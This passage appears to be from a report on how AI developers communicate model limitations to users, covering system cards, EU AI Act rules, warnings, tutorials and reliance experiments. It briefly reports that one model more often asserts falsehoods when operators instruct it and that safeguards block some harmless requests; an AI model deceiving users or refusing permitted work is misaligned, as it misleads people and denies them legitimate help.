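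A list of known failures can be short and still useful if it is specific. Google Cloud's product documentation warns that Gemini may have trouble with "edge cases", unusual situations that its training data does not represent well. This is true, but users can't tell whether their request is an edge case because they don't know what the training data contains. They would know which answers to check if the warning said "in September the best model misread a third of the clocks in one test, and people misread 9%". The numbers let users compare the model with people, who also misread clocks, and the date matters because developers may since have fixed the fault.

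If a task isn't on the list of weaknesses, people may also infer that the model is good at it. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to explain that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The revision concerns tests of whether the model behaves safely, but the same caution applies to everyday accuracy.

### What current system cards tell users

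System cards contain most of these forms of information, but an ordinary user has to search for the parts about everyday work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The chapter on capabilities starts on page 166, after the chapters on weapons, hacking, misuse, the model's conduct and its possible welfare. It reports more than 30 benchmarks. Some have names that indicate the kind of work involved, such as Legal Agent Benchmark, but most people would not know what others, such as CritPT-Corrected, test.

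The four-page summary at the front gives some useful warnings. Safeguards will block some harmless requests about biology or computer security. Mythos 5.1 complies more often than recent Claude models when an operator, such as a company using the model in its own product, tells it to assert a falsehood that it judges fairly harmless. Elsewhere, one short sentence covers how output quality varies by language, which matters a great deal to people who don't write in English.

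The most useful warning for someone who looks up facts is that Mythos 5.1, when answering from memory, gives more wrong answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It also gives more right answers and declines to answer less often, which makes the warning easy to misunderstand. Suppose the older model answered 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and the newer one answers 55 correctly and 27 incorrectly. The chance that a given answer is wrong would have risen from 29% to 33%, so a user should check the newer model's answers more often. A reader who looks only at the rise from 50 to 55 correct answers might miss this.

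The summary lists the areas where capabilities improved most, such as computer use and long professional tasks. It says the models beat their predecessors on "most" of the evaluations but doesn't list the exceptions. Fable 5.1 was also Anthropic's latest Fable model for only ten weeks, so a user who spent an evening reading its card in November would have been reading about an old version.

OpenAI publishes a shorter safety overview alongside the full GPT-6 Astra card. In it, OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, refuses fewer harmless ones and applies age limits more consistently for users under 18. These points will interest parents and employers, but they don't help someone decide whether to check Astra's reading of a photograph.

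Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says that model cards should give essential information, "including known limitations". But in July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for its robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 2 that, under "Known Limitations", only referred readers to the card for another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. That model's limits may well apply to the robotics model too, but a robot can also fail in ways that a chatbot can't.

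Documents that describe a model's strengths and weaknesses may serve their intended readers better than they serve the public. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) expresses the hope that its extra detail will help developers build on the model. An engineer choosing between two models for a product can look up an unfamiliar benchmark and run further tests, but a person with one question about a medicine probably won't do either.

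### Promises and legal duties

Leading AI companies have promised to disclose their models' limits. According to Fortune (2025), Google committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available without a model card, and Google said one was coming.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It requires providers to give companies that build products on these models enough documentation to understand what the models can and cannot do. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act does not require providers to give this documentation to the public.

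The Act has stricter rules for high-risk systems, which include many that screen job applicants, mark exams or assess people's credit. Under Article 13, the instructions for such a system must state its purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer, not to the applicant. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, which the article names as automation bias, and disregard or override their output.

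Under the 2024 text, these rules were to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the duties may take effect later than originally planned.

An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, so Articles 13 and 14 don't apply when someone asks it about a recipe or a tax form. The law may also help explain why system cards devote so much space to severe dangers. Anthropic's card refers to a compliance framework, under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and a Californian law, for assessing "systemic risk", which doesn't include errors like misreading a clock.

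### Whether users read and understand the documents

The experiments on hedges, explanations and displayed reasoning described earlier gave participants information alongside each answer. None tested whether people would read a model card beforehand and use it to decide what to ask. Morris and colleagues present their profiles as a theoretical proposal and did not test them on readers either. They believe profiles would help users match their trust to the task, but they concede that the information may confuse people and call for research on how to present it.

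The little indirect evidence available is mixed. None of the 20 students whom Seymour and colleagues watched using Copilot mentioned guidance from a developer, and people can't learn from documents they don't know exist. But Lee and See's evidence that people still rely on automation with known faults suggests that disclosing a weakness doesn't necessarily put people off a model, though a chatbot has far more possible faults than an industrial controller.

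Cards can also reach the public through other people. Morris and colleagues observe that people who want to compare models' safety often rely on individual blog posts or inconsistent comparisons of the documentation. A good summary by a journalist could inform many people who would never open the original card, but the journalist would in turn choose which strengths and failures to mention.

A randomised experiment could compare the five forms of disclosure. Researchers would give each group of participants a different document about the same model, give a control group none, and ask everyone to estimate the model's chance of succeeding at various tasks. Some tasks should not appear in any document, to show whether people generalise too far from what they read.

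The experiment would need many questions if it used the squared penalty described at the start. The user who expects 80% on both algebra and clocks, when the true figures are 95% and 65%, has an average expected penalty of 0.16. A user who learned both figures perfectly would still have an expected penalty of 0.1375, because nobody can foresee which answers will be wrong. Comparing people's estimates with the model's success rate over many runs would remove most of this noise.

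Participants in such an experiment would have the document in front of them, unlike most users. In a second test, researchers could show a random half of a real chatbot's users a link to the document. They could then record how many opened it and whether users shown the link checked more answers in the model's weak areas than the other users did.

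## Warnings, tutorials and interface design

A published document reaches only the people who open it. Developers can also put warnings in the chat window, teach users with examples or change how the product responds. Whether these measures help depends on whether people stop relying on wrong answers or correct ones.

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on half of a user's tasks, such as algebra, and 40% of the time on the other half, such as reading clocks. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −2, and not using the model 0. On average, using the model is worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.85 for an algebra task and 0.40 − 0.60 × 2 = −0.80 for a clock-reading task. The table shows what three messages would achieve if they changed the user's behaviour as described.

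| Message | What the user does | Average value per task |
|---|---|---|
| "This model is very accurate" | Uses it for everything | 0.025 |
| "This model can make mistakes" | Stops using it | 0 |
| "Use this model for algebra, not clocks" | Uses it only for algebra | 0.425 |

With these payoffs, the model is worth using if it has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. Its average accuracy is 67.5%, so a user who considers only the average could stop using it altogether if a general warning lowered their estimate by one percentage point. That user would avoid the clock errors but also lose the help with algebra.

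### General notices

Chatbots commonly carry a notice that they can make mistakes. The same notice appears with right and wrong answers, so it can remind people to check without showing them which answers are wrong. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a notice on 186 medical students. The students chose between two diagnoses in each of three written cases, read an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the diagnosis they had rejected, and could then change their minds. They switched 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

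This is weaker evidence against notices than the title suggests. The students gave ChatGPT's advice a weight of only 0.15, about half the average in earlier research, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. The data are compatible with the notice halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. Because the researchers wrote the cases to fit both diagnoses, the results cannot show whether students followed ChatGPT when it was wrong.

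In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They recruited 400 Americans to answer two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimate the contents of two jars of chickpeas or jelly beans. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions wrong about half the time.

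One group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Another group saw words highlighted in red if the model had given them a low probability. A third group read an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often, in per cent, people switched to the advice when their first answer to a logic question differed from it.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
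|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66 | 56 |
| Reminder to verify | 71 | 44 |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52 | 38 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58 | 37 |

Only the reminder clearly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted. It did not improve that ratio for the jar estimates, and no group's final answers to the logic questions were significantly more accurate than those of people who saw plain advice. Participants saw the reminder only four times, and Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a fixed notice that they see constantly, as they do with frequent false alarms.

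Stronger appeals for caution can backfire. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI* describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with the help of AI advice that got worse as the experiment went on. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

A warning can also change what people think of AI in general without changing how they treat a particular answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in it. The warning did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written.

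### Warnings about particular tasks

A warning can instead name the kind of request that calls for caution. Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a control group saw neither. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various questions.

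For higher-risk questions, which would usually need a clinician's interpretation, the average rating was 3.12 in the control group, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. Ratings for lower-risk questions did not change. A good warning should have this selective effect, although the researchers measured intentions, not what people later asked. The materials also reduced trust in ChatGPT's answers overall, which could eventually discourage people from asking the safer questions too.

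Ayre and colleagues sorted questions by risk rather than by how often ChatGPT gets them wrong. This is reasonable for health questions, where a rare error can do serious harm, but it doesn't teach people where the model is weak. In a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, participants who read descriptions of where an AI tended to fail caught more of its errors in three kinds of task.

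Chiang and Yin (2021) similarly found that a short text about an AI's poorer performance on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance, a result cited by Puppart and Aru (2025) in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. Such results are more promising than those for general notices, but there are few of them. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared error-prone and safer subject areas within one experiment, so it remains unclear how much people adjust their checking to the subject.

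### Tutorials with chosen successes and failures

Cabrera and colleagues used simulated AI systems, so they knew in advance where each one would fail. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find the weak and strong areas of a real system and teach them to users. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out the patterns from examples, and only half described them correctly, so the new tutorial supplies the descriptions.

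The method starts with records of how people do a task alone and when they choose to use the AI's answer. An algorithm groups similar examples and looks for groups where people would do better by relying on the AI more, or less, than they do. A language model then writes a short description of each group, using examples from outside the group to make the description more precise. In one trial, adding these outside examples changed the description of a set of apple pictures from "fruit" to "apple".

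Each lesson in the tutorial covers one group. The user tries an example with the AI's help and learns whether they and the AI were right. The user then sees the description of the group, how accurate people and the AI are on it, more examples, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI. At the end, users repeat the lessons they got wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the tutorial on spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs with an image-recognition system and on answering exam questions with GPT-3.5. While they worked, some participants also saw recommendations to use or ignore the AI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

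| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| Person with AI | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| After the tutorial | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| After the tutorial, with recommendations | 79.9 | 73.7 |
| With recommendations only | 81.4 | 69.8 |

The tutorial raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, and people who took it did better with the AI than people or the AI did alone. Part of the gain may have come from practice. A simpler tutorial that gave feedback on examples but no descriptions brought accuracy to 80.4%, and the gap between the two tutorials could be due to chance. All participants had read a card with the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several types of photograph, so the experiment shows what a tutorial adds to that information.

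The tutorial made no difference on the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so users had less to gain from learning when to ignore it. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, so users already had a warning. People who saw the recommendations without the tutorial took six seconds longer per question, and the recommendations may have made their answers worse.

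Results from the two tasks suggest that tutorials help most when people and the AI are about equally good overall but fail on different examples. Both AI systems are now old, and a tutorial for one narrow task is much easier to write than one for a general chatbot. Participants were also tested on the same kind of task they had practised, so the results don't show whether the lessons would help with other work.

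### Steps that make users think first

A product can also make people think before they accept an answer, by asking for their own answer first, delaying the AI's advice or holding back part of it. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, found that they could reduce over-reliance on an AI's incorrect suggestions about nutrition.

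In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, the AI implied its answers without stating them, so people had to follow its argument to find out which answer it supported, or finish its calculation to get its estimate. On the logic questions, this cut acceptance of wrong advice from 56% to 37%. Acceptance of right advice fell by less, and that fall could have been due to chance.

The side effects were clearer with the jars, where the missing step was a simple calculation. The researchers counted any move towards the AI's estimate as reliance. By that measure, leaving out the step reduced reliance on harmful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced reliance on helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Some people may have decided that the calculation was not worth the effort. Relative to the time they had spent on their first estimate, people given the incomplete answer took nearly twice as long over the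 advice as those given the full answer.

People in every group first answered alone, so these comparisons don't measure the effect of that step. Bo and colleagues note that it can itself encourage people to think. They included it to imitate someone who has already worked on a problem, such as a student checking homework, so their results may not apply to people who go straight to a chatbot.

Interruptions are also a poor fit for work such as drafting an email with AI suggestions. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly tested these measures on decisions with right and wrong options. For writing, it tries the less disruptive measure of telling users what values an AI may have. As the title indicates, people then relied on the AI less. This may help writers keep their own voice, but it isn't evidence that they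 can better spot bad suggestions.

### Sources, presentation and model names

Some interface changes make answers easier to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. According to Blanchard and colleagues' summary of the results, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may only make an answer seem complete. Links let users check the answer, but only if they open them and the source covers the point in question.

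Developers can also make a chatbot seem less human. In the "black box" experiment described earlier, this reduced the share of people who gave the AI every task, but it also lowered people's initial opinion of the AI. Descriptions of language models in general may also matter. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested whether such descriptions change how people rely on answers and reports "nuanced effects", not a simple rise or fall.

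A label on each answer could name the model that produced it. Someone who got a poor answer from an older voice model would have less reason to blame the newest text model, and could try the question again after an update. No one seems to have tested whether such labels improve users' judgement. Names like Luna and Sol mean little to people who don't follow AI, so a label might also need a description such as "faster, less accurate model". A famous name could also raise expectations. Bo and colleagues caution that people may expect different accuracy from "ChatGPT" than from an unnamed chatbot.

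More ambitious displays show what is happening inside a model. Karny and colleagues used a small model's internal activity to chart six traits, including empathy and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter or agree with the user). In an experiment with 246 people, the chart helped users predict and judge the chatbot's behaviour and reduced their overconfidence. A version that updated during the conversation worked better than a fixed one. Such a chart might warn users that a chatbot is becoming too agreeable, but the researchers did not test whether it helps people spot factual errors.

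### Declining and redirecting requests

A developer who knows that a model is bad at reading clocks could have it decline to read them. In the opening example, this would raise the average value per task from 0.025 to 0.425 without the user learning anything about the model. Real software would sometimes misjudge a request. If it declined 80% of the clock tasks and, by mistake, 10% of the algebra tasks, the value would be

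0.5 × 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.30

which is still far better than using the model for everything.

Declining a request loses some right answers and leaves users dissatisfied. Redirecting it to a better tool, model or person avoids some of these problems. If another tool read clocks correctly 90% of the time, the average value per task would rise to 0.775. ChatGPT's voice mode already redirects harder questions.

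No published experiment seems to have measured how people's reliance on a model's other answers changes when it declines or redirects requests in its weak areas. Gans's theoretical prediction is that once a model is good enough for people to use it for everything, such measures become less valuable as it improves further, because knowing where it fails is worth less. If accuracy on clocks rose from 40% to 60% in the example, using the model for everything would yield 0.325, so avoiding clocks would add only 0.10 per task instead of 0.40.

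Sending people to a stronger model will not fix errors that arise in the conversation. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used their ordinary sources. A product that asked users for missing details might therefore help more than one that switched models.

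### AI literacy training

AI literacy training teaches people how AI works, where it fails and how to use it. Short texts can make people more cautious without making them better at judging answers. Puppart and Aru randomly gave 36 Estonian high-school students a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and proper use, or only a brief introduction. The students then saw GPT-4o's solutions to eight mathematics puzzles, half of them wrong.

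Students who had read the longer text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the introduction group, a difference that could easily be chance. They accepted 63% of the right solutions, compared with 81%. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong solutions was therefore 14 points after the longer text and 25 after the introduction, so the longer text may have made students' judgement worse. But the study was very small, and the researchers excluded five students for reading the longer text too fast, which could have made the groups less comparable.

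Similarly, students who spent more time on wrong solutions tended to reject more of them, and the same was true of right solutions. Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance.

Practice in judging answers looks more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. At the workshop, pupils learned why chatbots make mistakes, then practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the answer and revising the prompt. Two days later, all 116 solved six science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts or their own. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information.

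Pupils who attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. Both groups accepted most of the complete prompts (74.4% and 79.2%). After using an incomplete prompt, the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop group's judgements of whether answers were correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, which suggests that they had learned more than general distrust.

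This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive. The school assigned whole classes by timetable, not at random, and 27 pupils who had attended the workshop missed the test. The test covered different subjects from the practice, so the pupils could apply what they had learned to new problems for at least two days. But they learned to notice poor prompts and incomplete answers, not which kinds of task a model is bad at.

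More training does not make people immune to AI errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy programme could consult GPT-4o about six invented patients. Those who received advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the training reduced the harm.

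Tests of AI knowledge are also a poor substitute for tests of judgement. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on AI literacy than a control group, but about the same on recognising AI persuasion and its influence on them. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did.

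### Why accurate messages are hard to provide

A specific message can go out of date with the next release, as a warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro's visual reasoning would have when Gemini 3 Pro came out. If accuracy on clocks in the opening example rose to 90%, someone who still followed the old warning would get 0.425 per task instead of 0.775. Mozannar and colleagues automated the search for weak areas, but their method still needs fresh records of how people work with and without the AI. Collecting those records is manageable for one product that detects traffic lights, but not for everything people ask a chatbot.

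The developer may also not know where the model is weak. A search can find only the failures in the examples it examines, and no set of examples covers every request people make. A wrong message is worse than none, because a user told to use the model for clocks and avoid it for algebra would lose 0.40 per task.

Companies also have commercial reasons to sound confident. All three measures that Bo and colleagues tested made people rate ChatGPT's advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made it seem less accurate. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that chatbots now give fewer medical disclaimers. Blanchard and colleagues point out that advertising can also cancel out a warning, because people who believe a company has vetted its chatbot may see no need to check its answers.

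The law provides some pressure in the other direction. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The same year, the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One case ended with a $193,000 penalty for DoNotPay, which had claimed without evidence that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer.

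Even an accurate message can contain too much detail. Morris and colleagues regard ten to twenty categories as manageable for a profile, but a user who wants help with a letter may not read even ten. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that a benchmark score of 85% may mean little to the public and proposes plain summaries of expected performance. A chatbot that can recognise the kind of task could also show only the warning that applies to the current request. The traffic-light experiment used recommendations of this kind, but adding them to the tutorial lengthened each decision from 5.9 to 7.6 seconds without improving accuracy.

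### Testing a message

A developer could randomly give some users the new message, some a general notice and some no message. Everyone would first answer a set of questions alone, then see the model's answers and decide whether to switch. The main results would be the shares of right and wrong advice that people accept. As in the study by Bo and colleagues, only cases where the user's first answer differs from the model's should count, because when the answers match, it is unclear whether the user relied on the model.

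Bo and colleagues divide the share of right advice that people accept by the share of wrong advice they accept. People can score higher on this ratio by hardly using the model. Someone who accepts 20% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice scores 2, while someone who accepts 90% and 50% scores 1.8. With the payoffs in the opening example and a model that is right 95% of the time, the first person would get 0.18 per answer and the second about 0.80. Developers should therefore report both shares and weigh them by how often the model is right and how much harm its errors do.

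The weight given to wrong answers relative to right ones can change which measure looks best. On the logic questions, highlighting doubtful words reduced acceptance of right advice by 14 points and of wrong advice by 18. If those reductions held at other levels of accuracy, and accepting a wrong answer did twice as much harm as accepting a right one did good, highlighting would help only with a model that was right less than 72% of the time. With a more accurate model, users would lose more by rejecting good advice than they gained by avoiding errors.

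Accurate models also make testing harder, because their errors are rare. To detect a fall from 50% to 40% in the acceptance of wrong advice, a study needs about 385 decisions about wrong advice in each group, and more if each person makes several. Puppart and Aru had about 70 per group. If a model is right 95% of the time, each group would need about 7,700 answers to include 385 errors. Researchers can show errors more often than they naturally occur, but this may make participants more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use. To check for this, a smaller group could see errors at the natural rate.

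The test should also include tasks that the message or tutorial did not mention. Suppose a tutorial shows the model misreading clocks. The test could include new clocks, pressure gauges (which the model also misreads) and algebra (which it does well). People who have learned the right lesson should accept fewer wrong readings of clocks and gauges, but as much correct algebra as before. Participants could also bid for the model's help with each kind of task, as people did for the diagram tool in the experiment by Anthis and colleagues. Their bids would show whether they would choose to use the model. Repeating the test some weeks later, and again after an update, would show whether people still notice the message and whether it is still true.
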